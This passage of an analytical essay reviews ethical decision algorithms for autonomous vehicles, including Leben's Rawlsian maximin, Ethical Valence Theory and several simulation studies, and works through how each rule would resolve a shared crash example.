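The scheme also requires a lot of surveillance. Every vehicle would carry a device that reports on it, and AVs would watch other road users for offences. Dubljević has the AVs register the truck's behaviour and spread the warning, but does not say who would check a tag, remove it or hear an appeal. Because the warning must work within seconds, any safeguard would have to come afterwards. For example, tags could expire quickly unless the police confirm them.

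Cecchini and colleagues respond to the privacy worry by proposing that the car assess people only as drivers, passengers or pedestrians, and ignore their private lives, jobs and gender. They list four possible sources of evidence: the type of vehicle, including whether someone has reported it stolen; the driver's history of incidents; the ethics setting of another AV, if owners can choose one; and driving style. They consider driving style the best for privacy, because anyone on the road can see it.

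This evidence also leads cars to misjudge the driver rushing to hospital. Checking a driver's record might reduce such mistakes, but it would require a database that cars could search, and an old crash could count against someone who is now driving well. The scheme therefore has no obvious way to reduce false tags without collecting more data and weakening privacy.

### From how people judge to how a car should act

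Even perfect data on how people judge wouldn't show how they ought to judge. Dubljević accepts this as a useful warning. Employers pay women less than men, for instance, but that doesn't show that they should. However, Dubljević argues that facts about people can matter to ethics, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Dubljević presumes the ADC model to be morally sound because it combines the intuitions behind three major moral theories, and asks critics to show otherwise.

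The principle that "ought implies can" rules out duties that no one could carry out. Engineers can program a car to follow a selfish rule, a utilitarian rule or a weighted mixture, so the principle excludes none of them. Combining three theories doesn't guarantee a sound result, because the theories conflict in exactly the cases where the car needs guidance, and the weights determine which one prevails.

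A more modest defence is that people are more likely to trust a car whose behaviour makes sense to them. That is a good reason to study their judgments, but not a way to choose which ones an engineer should copy. The ethicists who read about a driver breaking a rule found it more acceptable than obeying, while those who watched it on video found it less acceptable. Someone has to decide which reaction the car should follow, and collecting more ratings of the same kind can't settle that question.

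## The Rawlsian algorithm and Ethical Valence Theory

In the worked emergency, braking would expose A and B to a risk of 0.45 each, while swerving onto the pavement would expose C to a risk of 0.60. The utilitarian car swerves because the risks from braking add up to 0.90. But no one would bear that total, and C's risk is higher than A's or B's. The Rawlsian algorithm and Ethical Valence Theory both build on this observation by comparing one person's harm with another's instead of adding the harms together.

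### Choosing without knowing who you are

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, offers an alternative to the utilitarian car, based on John Rawls's idea of choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides everything that sets people apart. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) explains that in a crash, the veil would hide whether someone is a passenger or a pedestrian. Anyone might turn out to be the worst-off person, so Leben, like Rawls, expects people behind the veil to choose maximin, the rule that picks the option in which the worst-off person fares best.

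Leben's later book, *Ethics for Robots* (2019), explains why such an agreement should carry moral weight. Leben thinks that morality evolved to make self-interested creatures cooperate, so he judges moral theories by whether they always secure cooperation. Utilitarianism, which maximizes total welfare, fails this test in what Leben calls the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma. Sean and Ethan get 2 points each if both cooperate, but if Ethan exploits Sean, Ethan gets 1,000 and Sean gets nothing. Exploitation gives a much higher total, so a utilitarian would tell Sean to accept it.

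The implications for crashes are less clear. Sean and Ethan can both gain by cooperating, but in a dilemma somebody loses whatever the car does. A theory could be the best at securing cooperation and still give poor answers when cooperation can't help.

### Finding the worst-off person

The Rawlsian algorithm needs a list of the people involved, a list of possible actions, and each person's probability of survival under each action. It finds the lowest survival probability for each action and picks the action where that figure is highest.

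Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post summarising the article, works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car slows down without swerving, each pedestrian has a 5 per cent chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 per cent chance. In either case, anyone the car doesn't endanger has a 99 per cent chance. The worst-off person has a better chance if the car slows down, so the Rawlsian car does that and probably kills the four pedestrians. The expected number of deaths is about 3.8, compared with 1.0 for swerving. If the 5 and 1 per cent chances were swapped, the Rawlsian car would swerve. A utilitarian car would swerve in both cases.

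In the worked emergency, the car can compare risks instead of chances of survival. The highest risk to any one person is 0.45 if the car brakes, 0.60 if it drives onto the pavement and 0.35 if it hits the barrier, so it hits the barrier. The passenger then bears more risk than anyone else, but the rule does not favour sacrificing passengers. If the passenger's risk at the barrier were 0.46, the car would brake and probably hit A and B.

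In the 2017 version, the car handles ties by deleting every figure that ties for worst and comparing what is left. If nothing is left, it chooses at random. If the passenger and the pedestrians in the blog's example all had a 5 per cent chance of survival when endangered, the car would delete all the 5s, then all the 99s, and choose at random between endangering one person and endangering four.

Leben's book replaces this rule with leximin, which deletes only one tied figure from each action at a time. After the first deletion, slowing down still leaves three pedestrians at 5 per cent, while swerving leaves only people at 99 per cent, so the car swerves. Leben changed the rule because the old one could not distinguish payoffs of (1, 2, 2) from payoffs of (1, 1, 2), although the first set is better for one person and worse for nobody.

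The choice of payoff also matters. Leben would let the car use physical facts that affect injury, such as age and size, but not social facts such as race or occupation. Leben also considers multiplying each person's chance of survival by their remaining years of healthy life, because people behind the veil might prefer to save someone with more years left. Combined with maximin, this can have the opposite effect. Suppose one person has 30 healthy years left and another has 5, and the car must give one a 90 per cent chance of survival and the other 10 per cent. Favouring the first person gives scores of 27 and 0.5, while favouring the second gives 3 and 4.5. Maximin favours the person with 5 years left, because the lowest score is then 3 rather than 0.5. If the car instead minimised the largest expected loss of years, it would favour the other person. Leben hesitates over the idea for a different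 reason, that it comes close to weighing people by their social value.

To turn the rule into software, Leben gives each path a harm value for every person it endangers, based on factors such as relative speed, angle of impact and how well a vehicle protects the person. In one example, hitting a cyclist has a value of 10 for the passenger and 80 for the cyclist. A utilitarian car scores this path at 90, a selfish car at 10 and a Rawlsian car at 80. The car treats the scores as hills in a landscape that slopes down to its destination, and it steers around the highest ones.

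The slope and the hills add together, so a strong enough pull towards the destination could outweigh the danger to somebody. Leben accepts this as a drawback of the theory. An engineer who didn't accept it would have to limit the weight of the mobility term or apply maximin before considering mobility. Leben also predicts that a utilitarian rule would lead to fewer collisions in total and a Rawlsian rule to fewer fatal ones. Simulations can test this prediction.

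### When many people are almost as badly off

Maximin ignores how many people face a risk just below the highest one. Suppose the barrier path in the worked emergency exposed ten pedestrians to a risk of 0.34 each. P's risk of 0.35 would still be the highest on that path, so the car would still choose the barrier path over the pavement, where C faces 0.60, even though the total risk would be 3.75 on the barrier path and 0.62 on the pavement. The car would make the same choice with a hundred pedestrians. Leximin doesn't change this, because under leximin the number of people matters only when risks are exactly equal, and estimates from sensor data rarely will be.

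Keeling (2017) concludes in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that there is reason to reject the algorithm. One of Keeling's points is that Leben's parties behind the veil may be choosing between gambles rather than distributing primary goods, as Rawls's parties do. Primary goods are things that anyone would want whatever their plans in life. Survival is a primary good, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is one.

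Keeling notes that with complete information, leximin saves the greater number when it must choose between one person and many. If the outcomes were known, everyone who would die would tie for worst-off, and the rule would count them. So the car ignores the ten pedestrians largely because its algorithm treats an estimated chance of survival as if it were the good itself.

Keeling also relies on the Archimedean property, a standard assumption in decision theory. It implies that someone who prefers a good outcome to a mediocre one would accept a tiny chance of a terrible outcome to get the good one. People do this whenever they drive somewhere for pleasure. Maximin can forbid taking such a risk. Suppose one path gives 99 people a 99 per cent chance of survival and one person a 1 per cent chance, while another gives all 100 a 2 per cent chance. The first path would leave about 98 survivors and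 the second about 2, but maximin picks the second. It would still pick the second with a million people, even though somebody behind the veil would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being the worst-off.

A defender could reply that people behind the veil don't know the odds of being any particular person, as Rawls stipulated for his parties. But the car estimates how many people each path endangers, so the veil would have to hide information that the software already has. Leben is also unclear about the odds, because he sometimes gives the parties "an equal chance" of being each person. With an equal chance of being P, C or any of the ten pedestrians, a self-interested person would choose the pavement, because their average risk would be 0.05 there and 0.31 if the car hit the barrier.

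Leben partly concedes this objection, arguing in his book that the equal suffering of many people is worse than the equal suffering of one, so numbers matter when the harms are the same size. That resolves the coin toss between one person and four, but not the case of the ten pedestrians at 0.34. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben also replies that every moral rule produces counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. This is probably true, but a utilitarian can say the same, so it gives no reason to prefer maximin.

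Some philosophers defend a compromise in which smaller harms add up only if each is close enough in size to the largest one. Ten risks of 0.34 could then outweigh one of 0.60, but no number of bruises could outweigh a death. This avoids the worst results of both maximin and simple addition, though someone would have to decide how close in size the harms must be.

### Claims, valences and thresholds

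Ethical Valence Theory gives designers more to adjust than the Rawlsian algorithm does. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles: The AV Ethics Project* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on how the car behaves. This claim is a reason for the car to protect that person, and it gets stronger as their expected injury gets worse. The theory borrows from Scanlon's contractualism the restriction that each claim concerns one person and claims cannot be added together.

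Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it for the car to protect them. In the paper's sample ranking, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. "Young" means up to 18 and "old" means 65 or over.

The car uses claims and valences only in a dilemma, which the paper defines as a situation where every action would endanger its passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. It then estimates harm from the change in speed that a collision would cause:

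harm = vulnerability × change in speed

The vulnerability factor is 1 divided by (1 minus the probability of serious injury), so it rises as serious injury becomes more likely. The car averages harm over the possible results of each action, since steering may not go as planned.

It also compares the change in speed with a threshold for severe injury, typically the change at which the chance of serious injury is 10 per cent. The threshold is 6.94 metres per second (about 25 kilometres per hour) for a pedestrian and 7.78 metres per second (about 28 kilometres per hour) for people in a frontal collision.

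Finally, a moral profile determines how the car balances its passengers' safety against everyone else's. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

### The altruistic car that hits a child

The paper tests these profiles on an AV carrying one young and two adult passengers. The AV can go left into a car with one young and one old occupant, straight on into a young pedestrian, or right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the other car's occupants and then the AV's.

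| Initial speed of the AV | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the lower speed, the profiles behave as their names suggest. The wall would not severely injure the passengers, so the altruistic car hits it to spare the child. The egoistic car hits the child at about 20 kilometres per hour, because that is below the threshold for a pedestrian.

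At the higher speed, the two cars reverse their choices. Hitting the wall or the other car would put the AV's passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car gives them priority and hits the child. Hitting the child or the other car would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk, so the egoistic car gives up its passengers' safety and hits the wall. These choices follow from the definitions, but a buyer who chose "altruism" would probably not expect the car to hit the child.

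The thresholds also make the car's behaviour change abruptly. The altruistic car would hit the wall if the impact speed were just below 28 kilometres per hour, but would hit the child if it were just above. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that switching from protecting one party to protecting the other may seem extreme, and note that a profile could reduce both harms together. A gradual trade-off would remove the jump, but it would also weaken the guarantee that the car will not severely injure its own passengers for someone else's sake.

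The same reversal can occur in the worked emergency. Suppose that everyone is an adult, so that pedestrians outrank the passenger, and that a risk of 0.3 or more counts as severe. The barrier would put P at a risk of 0.35, so the altruistic car rules it out. Braking puts pedestrians at lower individual risk than swerving onto the pavement (0.45 compared with 0.60), so the car brakes and probably hits A and B. Both options would put a pedestrian at severe risk, so the egoistic car hits the barrier, which puts no pedestrian at a risk above 0.20. If the threshold were 0.4 instead, the altruistic car would choose the barrier too.

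This calculation treats A and B as individuals, but the paper also has a rule for groups, which gives preference to the group with more highly ranked members. If A and B count as a group, they outrank C, and the altruistic car swerves onto the pavement to protect them. The number of people can therefore still determine the outcome through the valences, even though the theory does not add up claims.

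### A passenger's claim to be favoured

Both profiles treat passengers as a separate category, which a strict utilitarian would reject. Evans and colleagues argue that passengers reasonably expect some loyalty from a car that acts on their behalf. A parent who was driving would try to protect their child, and may expect the car to do the same. They call this a "morally admirable" kind of partiality and distinguish it from a rule that counts only the passenger's interests.

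In a selfish car, nothing overrides the passenger's claim. Threshold egoism treats being a passenger as one reason among several, so severe danger to someone with a higher valence can override that claim. In the worked emergency, with the 0.3 threshold, a car using threshold egoism hits the barrier, whereas a selfish car would brake.

Still, the egoistic car in the paper's example favours its passengers considerably. At the lower speed, it hits a child pedestrian to spare its three passengers a 22 km/h collision with a wall. The impact is below the threshold for severe injury to the child, but the child has no seat belt or airbag and gains nothing from the trip.

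The fact that passengers expect loyalty from a car also doesn't show that the car should favour them. Pedestrians may equally expect a stranger's car not to favour its passengers over them, and they never agreed to be treated this way. The argument for loyalty is strongest for people who own the car or rely on it to carry their family. A robotaxi passenger has paid for a journey, which supports a claim to reasonable safety but perhaps not to priority over pedestrians.

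Evans and colleagues also rely on a practical argument made in the debate over the surveys, that people may refuse to use a car whose behaviour they find unacceptable.

### Who sets the valences

Under the theory, designers choose the profile, and surveys of the public help determine the valences. The car could learn people's traits from its sensors, what its passengers tell it, or devices that other road users carry. According to the paper, possible criteria include age, health, income and occupation, but most criteria would be controversial. More detailed valences would match public opinion more closely, but they would also make the car discriminate in more ways.

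The two parts of the theory can easily overlap, for example on age. An old person is more likely to suffer a serious injury, which strengthens their claim. A society may also want to give old people a higher or lower valence for cultural reasons. If survey participants favour old people because they are frail, a car that uses both the claim and the valence counts their frailty twice. To avoid this, designers would need to ask participants for their reasons as well as their preferences.

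The choice of traits may also be narrower in practice. Evans and colleagues note that the German ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions based on personal features, which would rule out the age groups in their sample ranking. The car could still distinguish types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians, by how vulnerable they are. But the claims already measure most of this vulnerability, so a valence based on it would add little.

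Three years later, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, give valences a more limited purpose. A valence should bring in factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability when considering physical harm alone would lead to an unacceptable decision. It should not measure a person's popularity, as they think the Moral Machine arguably did. But they still list age and gender among the possible criteria, so the new definition leaves it unclear which criteria a valence may include.

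### A machine that makes no moral decisions

The 2023 chapter also argues that such a car is not a moral agent, because it calculates with numbers whose meaning it doesn't understand, and values such as dignity cannot be reduced to a calculation. The chapter compares the car to an imaginary coffee machine that decides by itself whom to serve. If the machine served young men but never old women, people would rightly call the result discriminatory, although the machine has no opinions about age or gender. Someone must therefore constrain what the machine does, and the moral responsibility stays with the people who design, make and deploy it.

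This view fits the 2020 procedure, in which the car applies the principle its designers chose without evaluating which principle is right. But the later chapter lets designers choose from more rules, even some that add up harms. It also applies the weights in ordinary driving, where the car would leave more room for people with stronger claims.

One of the new rules is close to Leben's. It minimises the largest expected harm, adjusted for valence, but first excludes actions that break the traffic code or endanger people who had no part in the situation. Evans and colleagues suggest, for example, a strict ban on driving onto the pavement. In the worked emergency, this ban protects C before the car compares expected harms. If all valences are equal and swerving into the barrier breaks no traffic rule, the car then hits the barrier, because the largest expected harm is 0.35 rather than 0.45.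 An egalitarian rule multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of how unequal the outcome is.

A third, utilitarian rule multiplies each person's expected harm by a weight for their valence and adds up the results, so a small change in one weight can change the choice. Suppose that everyone in the worked emergency has a weight of 1 except C, who gets extra protection as a bystander. With a weight of 1.2 for C, the pavement scores 0.74 and the barrier 0.75, so the car swerves towards C. With a weight of 1.25, the pavement scores 0.77 and the car hits the barrier. In the authors' view, whoever picked the weight, rather than the car, made that decision.

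## Simulated emergencies under different moral policies

The risks in the worked emergency are invented. A simulation has to calculate them from speeds, masses and steering angles, so it can show consequences of a rule that are hard to see in the formula. *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020), by some of the researchers behind Ethical Valence Theory, compares three moral theories in the same simulated crash. Two pedestrians suddenly step into the road in front of an AV. The AV can't stop in time, so it moves into the opposite lane to avoid them. The researchers then place an oncoming car right in front of it. Every remaining action ends in a collision with the car, a pedestrian or the barriers beyond the pavement.

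### How the simulated car decides

The AV plans with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. The model tracks the AV's position, direction, speed and steering angle. At each half-second step, the AV can speed up, hold its speed or slow down, and turn its wheels at one of five rates, giving 15 possible actions. An action usually has the intended result with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the AV ends up where a slightly different steering action would have taken it. A reward function favours staying close to the route and arriving quickly, and penalises breaking traffic rules or getting too close to other road users. The planner looks four steps (two seconds) ahead and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

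The AV uses moral theory only when every action leads to a collision. It then stops using the reward function and estimates harm as vulnerability multiplied by change in speed, a formula that Ethical Valence Theory also uses. The model treats two colliding vehicles as points that stick together, so the lighter one changes speed more. The AV weighs 2,185 kilograms with its load and the oncoming car weighs 1,145, so the oncoming car's speed changes almost twice as much. When the AV hits a pedestrian, the model assumes that the pedestrian takes on the AV's full speed and that the AV suffers no harm.

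The car chooses between these harms using one of three rules. The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm. The contractarian rule, which is related to Leben's maximin, starts with the action that spreads expected harm most evenly, as measured by the standard deviation. It switches to an action with a lower maximum harm only if this leaves nobody worse off. The egalitarian rule multiplies each road user's expected harm by a measure of its distance from the average, adds up the results and picks the action with the lowest total.

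In the worked emergency, the rules would produce these scores:

| Option | Standard deviation (contractarian) | Total risk (utilitarian) | Weighted total (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.045 |
| Swerve onto pavement | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.119 |
| Swerve into barrier | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.009 |

The contractarian and egalitarian cars hit the barrier, and the utilitarian car swerves towards C. But de Moura and colleagues don't separately count passengers in the same vehicle or pedestrians who are close together. If A and B counted as one road user, the utilitarian total for braking would fall to 0.46, and the utilitarian car would brake and probably hit them both.

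### Why the egalitarian car did worst

In the simulation, all three cars hit a pedestrian. The utilitarian car slowed down before hitting the pedestrian at 3.1 metres per second (about 11 kilometres per hour). The contractarian car held its speed and collided at 4 metres per second, while the egalitarian car sped up and collided at 4.5 metres per second. De Moura and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian rule had the worst consequences in this example.

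The published figures for the egalitarian car show what went wrong. These are three of its options, all of which involve steering hard in the same direction:

| Action | AV | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Oncoming car | Sum of harms | Egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3.77 | 3.34 | 0 | 7.20 | 14.31 | 95.06 |
| Hold speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0 | 0.735 | 5.81 | 50.00 |
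| Speed up | 0.431 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.824 | 10.77 | 46.05 |

The scores match the total obtained by multiplying each road user's harm by the square of its difference from the average harm, then adding up the results. If the car holds its speed, the average is 1.45 and the first pedestrian's harm is 3.24 above it, which contributes about 49 of the 50 points. If the car speeds up and hits the second pedestrian too, the average rises to 2.69. The first pedestrian's harm is then 2.22 above the average and contributes 24 points, while the second pedestrian's adds 17. The score falls because the first pedestrian is no longer the only one badly harmed.

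Speeding up is worse than holding speed for every road user in the table. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making things more equal by harming some people without helping anyone. Many egalitarians reject levelling down, so the result counts against this formula more than against the idea of sharing harm fairly. The contractarian rule has a safeguard because it can switch from the most equal action to one that reduces the largest harm and leaves nobody worse off. De Moura and colleagues suggest replacing the variance with another measure.

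Counting people who are in no danger can also change the car's choice. Suppose a fifth person is standing far enough from the crash that their expected harm is 0 whatever the car does. Including this person lowers the average, and the score becomes about 59 for holding speed and 68 for speeding up. The car would now hold its speed and spare the second pedestrian.

### Different figures for the same action

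The differences between the other two cars are harder to interpret. De Moura and colleagues report that the AV was in the same state when each rule took over, but they publish different expected harms for the same actions under each rule. Slowing down while steering hard has a total harm of 10.58 in the contractarian figures, 4.96 in the utilitarian ones and 14.31 in the egalitarian ones. In the contractarian figures, this action harms only the people in the two vehicles, while in the utilitarian figures most of the harm falls on the first pedestrian.

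The mismatch may arise because the planner counts harm from later collisions when it evaluates earlier choices, and each rule may choose differently later on. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, so it is only safe to compare options within one set of figures.

Applying each rule to all three sets of figures shows that the contractarian and utilitarian rules always pick the same action from the published options. In the contractarian figures, both hold the car's speed, which exposes both pedestrians to harm. In the utilitarian figures, both slow the car down. The egalitarian rule agrees with them in those two sets and differs only in the egalitarian figures. The gap between impacts at 4 and 3.1 metres per second is therefore weak evidence of a difference between contractarian and utilitarian cars, since it may come entirely from the inputs.

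### Low speeds and a two-second horizon

The crashes were also mild. De Moura and colleagues set the vulnerability factor to 1 for everyone because the changes in speed were too small to register on the fatality curves they used. All the expected changes in speed were below the thresholds for severe injury in Ethical Valence Theory. A real dilemma at 50 kilometres per hour could turn out differently, because the danger to a pedestrian and the danger to someone wearing a seat belt rise at different rates as speed increases.

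Setting the factor to 1 also makes the AV more likely to hit pedestrians. When two vehicles collide in this model, their changes in speed always add up to the speed at which they were approaching each other, which in a head-on crash is the AV's speed plus the oncoming car's. The harm to a pedestrian is roughly the AV's speed alone, so a utilitarian AV will usually count a head-on crash as worse than hitting a pedestrian. In the utilitarian figures, a pedestrian's harm would have to count about 2.4 times as much as a vehicle occupant's for the AV to hit the oncoming vehicle instead.

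The researchers had to create the dilemma by hand, moving the oncoming car in front of the AV in a single step. In other runs, the car approached normally from different distances. When the car started at the 100-metre mark, the AV went around the pedestrians and returned to its lane. At 80 metres, the planner began the same manoeuvre without being able to predict how it would end, and the AV couldn't complete it and hit the wall beyond the pavement.

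The AV could have avoided the crash at 80 metres by looking one step, or half a second, further ahead, which would have helped more than any moral rule. However, the extra step raised the total calculation time from 60 seconds to 802, and even 60 seconds is far too slow for a real car. Because the crash was avoidable, the simulation can't show how often a well-designed AV would face a dilemma. When the oncoming car started at 40 metres, the AV slowed down but kept moving until the path was clear, while a human driver would perhaps have stopped and waited.

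### Five theories as ranked concerns

Other researchers have started from priorities instead of a harm formula. In the University of Sheffield doctoral thesis *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) designed a car that lets its user choose among five theories: utilitarianism, distributive justice, Kantian ethics, altruism and ethical egoism. Each theory ranks the same eight concerns, such as harming as few people as possible, protecting passengers and protecting people outside the vehicle. All five theories rank the bottom four concerns, which include animals and objects, in the same order.

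A belief-desire-intention agent applies the ranking. This type of program stores its goals, the plan it has committed to and information about its surroundings. The agent first tries to brake, and if there isn't enough time, it steers left, steers right or keeps going. Millan Blanquel varied the theory and the scene, and recorded which manoeuvre the agent chose and why. The car always started at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour).

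| Scene | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, empty lane on the left | turns left, hits nobody | turns left, hits nobody |
| Two pedestrians ahead and to the right, oncoming lorry on the left | keeps going, hits a pedestrian | turns left, hits the lorry |
| One passenger, two pedestrians ahead, parked car on the right | hits the parked car | hits the parked car |
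| Two passengers, one pedestrian ahead, parked car on the right | keeps going, hits the pedestrian | hits the parked car |

Five theories produced only two patterns of behaviour. Millan Blanquel attributes the overlap to the small number of manoeuvres and argues that the reasoning matters more than the final choice. The overlap may also come from the algorithms. The Kantian and altruist settings follow almost the same steps, so they could hardly have behaved differently. The utilitarian and egoist settings both depend on whether there are more passengers or more people outside. A legal limit stops the egoist car from harming two or more people to save one, which removes most of the cases where it would be more selfish than the utilitarian car. The two could differ when the numbers are equal, but no scene tested this.

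The last scene shows how much an agent's choice depends on the way a moral theory is turned into code. The utilitarian agent hits the one pedestrian to protect its two passengers because they are the larger group. It doesn't consider how badly they would be hurt by hitting the parked car instead. The thesis has a severity score that could have helped. The score adds a number for the type of crash to a number for the type of object, and comes to 0.31 for the parked car and 0.57 for a pedestrian. A utilitarian agent that added up expected harm might well choose the parked car. The simulated agent follows something closer to majority rule, which protects the larger group from even a minor injury when doing so seriously injures someone else.

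The severity score is also flawed because it uses American statistics on how many deaths each type of crash has caused, so a common type can score higher than a rarer but more dangerous one. The thesis lists 0.072 for a rear-end collision and only 0.010 for a head-on one, although the agent's records use 0.072 for head-on crashes. The lorry scene has one passenger in the set-up but two in the results, which matters because the utilitarian agent decides by comparing head counts.

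Millan Blanquel concludes that the agent captures each theory successfully, because its decisions match the rankings. This tests whether the program does what its designer intended, but not whether the rankings represent the theories well, and Millan Blanquel recommends a wider discussion with philosophers. The simulation also left out uncertainty and assumed that hitting a pedestrian is always fatal.

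In the worked emergency, the car would probably hit the barrier under all five settings. Even the egoist setting favors the people outside because they outnumber the single passenger, and an agent that doesn't use probabilities would assume that hitting the barrier leaves A and B unharmed. The egoist car would then choose differently from the selfish car, which brakes.

### The traffic jam behind the crash

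Both of these simulations stop at the collision, but a crash also affects everyone stuck behind it. Im, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Traffic Impacts of the Utilitarian Robotic Autonomous Vehicle*, measured this effect on a virtual one-kilometre stretch of a four-lane motorway in South Korea. Five minutes into each run, an oncoming vehicle crosses the centre line into the AV's path. In the first scenario, the AV fails to assess the situation and crashes head-on. In the other two, it compares the safety ratings of the oncoming vehicle and a vehicle in the next lane to choose which one to hit. It stays in its lane and hits the oncoming vehicle in the second scenario, and changes lanes and hits the other vehicle in the third.

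Im and colleagues ran each scenario at least 30 times at each of three traffic densities. They measured average speeds for ten minutes after the crash and converted the delay into a congestion cost, which the table gives in millions of won.

| Traffic | Head-on, no assessment | Head-on, chosen | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 56 | 51 | 66 |
| Moderate | 165 | 187 | 476 |
| At capacity | 209 | 208 | 569 |

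The lane change cost the most at every traffic density because it blocked both lanes in the AV's direction, while a head-on crash left one open. In moderate traffic, vehicles in those lanes averaged about 16 kilometres per hour ten minutes after a lane change, compared with 29 after the AV's chosen head-on crash. The researchers suggest that a chosen crash also helps traffic recover, because the AV can warn the vehicles behind it. But the costs in the first two columns are close, and in moderate traffic the unassessed crash cost less.

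The AV's supposedly utilitarian decision was an incomplete application of the theory because it was based only on the safety of the two vehicles and left out the delay. Including the delay could have changed the decision. At full capacity, the lane change adds 361 million won of congestion compared with the chosen head-on crash, while the study's most expensive type of crash, with serious injuries in both vehicles, costs 59 million won.

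That comparison looks absurd mainly because the study's crash costs cover medical bills, vehicle damage and incidental expenses but no deaths. If changing lanes prevented one death, and society valued that life at more than 361 million won, the lane change would be the better choice even at capacity. Some philosophers would still object to the calculation because they don't think any number of short delays can outweigh a death, and the simulation can't settle that disagreement.

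### Newer comparisons

Recent simulations more often study ordinary driving, where AVs spend nearly all their time. Tolksdorf and colleagues, for example, compared egoistic, altruistic and collective cost formulas. They ran each scene seven times, once with the egoistic formula and three times with each of the others, varying how uncertain other road users were about the AV's next move. They measured risk from each perspective, distance travelled and the gap to the nearest road user.

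The altruistic car had the highest overall risk. At T-junctions, it also drove closer to others than the egoistic car did, with an average distance to the nearest road user of between 3.6 and 4.0 metres, compared with 4.1. It also covered less ground. The collective car considered other people's perspectives but didn't always give way. When approaching a merge, it sped up into a narrow gap if the other drivers could easily predict its path, and slowed down to wait for a larger gap if they couldn't.

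The 2026 study's result for altruism is compatible with the apparently contrary result in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021). In that older simulation, altruistic AVs on a motorway significantly reduced collisions and increased the average distance that all vehicles travelled. However, those AVs gave weight to other vehicles' interests alongside their own, which is closer to the collective formula, while the altruistic car in the 2026 study ignored the risk from its own perspective. The AVs in the 2021 paper also learned to drive in traffic with other AVs, whereas the traffic in the 2026 study didn't react. Given these differences, neither result supports a general claim about altruistic cars.

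*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) simulates an automated vehicle overtaking a vulnerable road user and scores its behaviour from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfies each stakeholder's ethical priorities. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) use reinforcement learning, so the car's policy comes from training rather than from a hand-written rule.

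### Which consequences count

The measure chosen for a simulation can decide which policy does best, as it probably did when Kumfer and Burgess counted deaths. Tolksdorf and colleagues judged overall risk by averaging the AV's perspective and everyone else's, which is the quantity that the collective car tries to reduce. Such results are still useful, because a planner with a short horizon can fail at its own goal, and because they show the size of the difference between policies. But an egoist could accept that the collective car reduces overall risk and still reject it, because an egoist has a different aim.

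Simulation is most useful as moral evidence when it reveals something that a rule's own supporters would reject. For example, someone who values equality can see that the egalitarian car sped up to hit a second pedestrian and decide that the formula doesn't express what they meant. A utilitarian can likewise object to a formula that ignores how badly the car's passengers would be hurt, or one that leaves out a traffic jam.

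More simulation runs can't settle a dispute over a rule that already works exactly as its supporters intend. In the worked emergency, the pavement has the lowest total risk, while the barrier has the lowest risk for the worst-off person. A better simulation could correct these risk estimates, but it couldn't show which of the two should matter more. De Moura and colleagues therefore decline to recommend any of their three rules. They also want future cars to have some absolute prohibitions, because an action may be unjustifiable even if it minimises harm. Evans and colleagues similarly call their work on Ethical Valence Theory a "what if" study, meant to help legislators and regulators see what would follow from a moral profile before they decide whether to allow it.

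## The Munich planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) combined several moral rules in a single cost function, so that each has some influence on every path the car takes. De Moura and colleagues, by contrast, tested moral rules one at a time. The Munich planner applies its cost function in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies.

### From who dies to who bears the risk

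The work began with *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler, Betz and colleagues, 2021), which discussed several ethical theories and argued for the ethics of risk, a branch of philosophy about when people may expose others to danger. For a moving car, this replaces the trolley problem's question of who should die with the question of how much risk each person should bear. The trolley problem is the special case where every outcome has a probability of 0 or 1.

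Theories of fair distribution often deal with things like money or donor organs, where the total stays the same however people divide it. Geisslinger (2024) notes in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis on the planner, that a car's choice of path can change the total risk as well as who bears it. Risk also combines probability and severity, so a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same expected harm. A rule that fairly divides a fixed sum of money may therefore work badly for risk.

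### Four steps

The planner first samples smooth two-second paths by varying how far the AV moves sideways and what speed it reaches. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user. A neural network predicts where each of them could be at every tenth of a second and how likely each position is. The probability of a collision is the total probability of the positions that the AV would overlap. The planner multiplies this by the estimated harm and keeps the highest value along the path.

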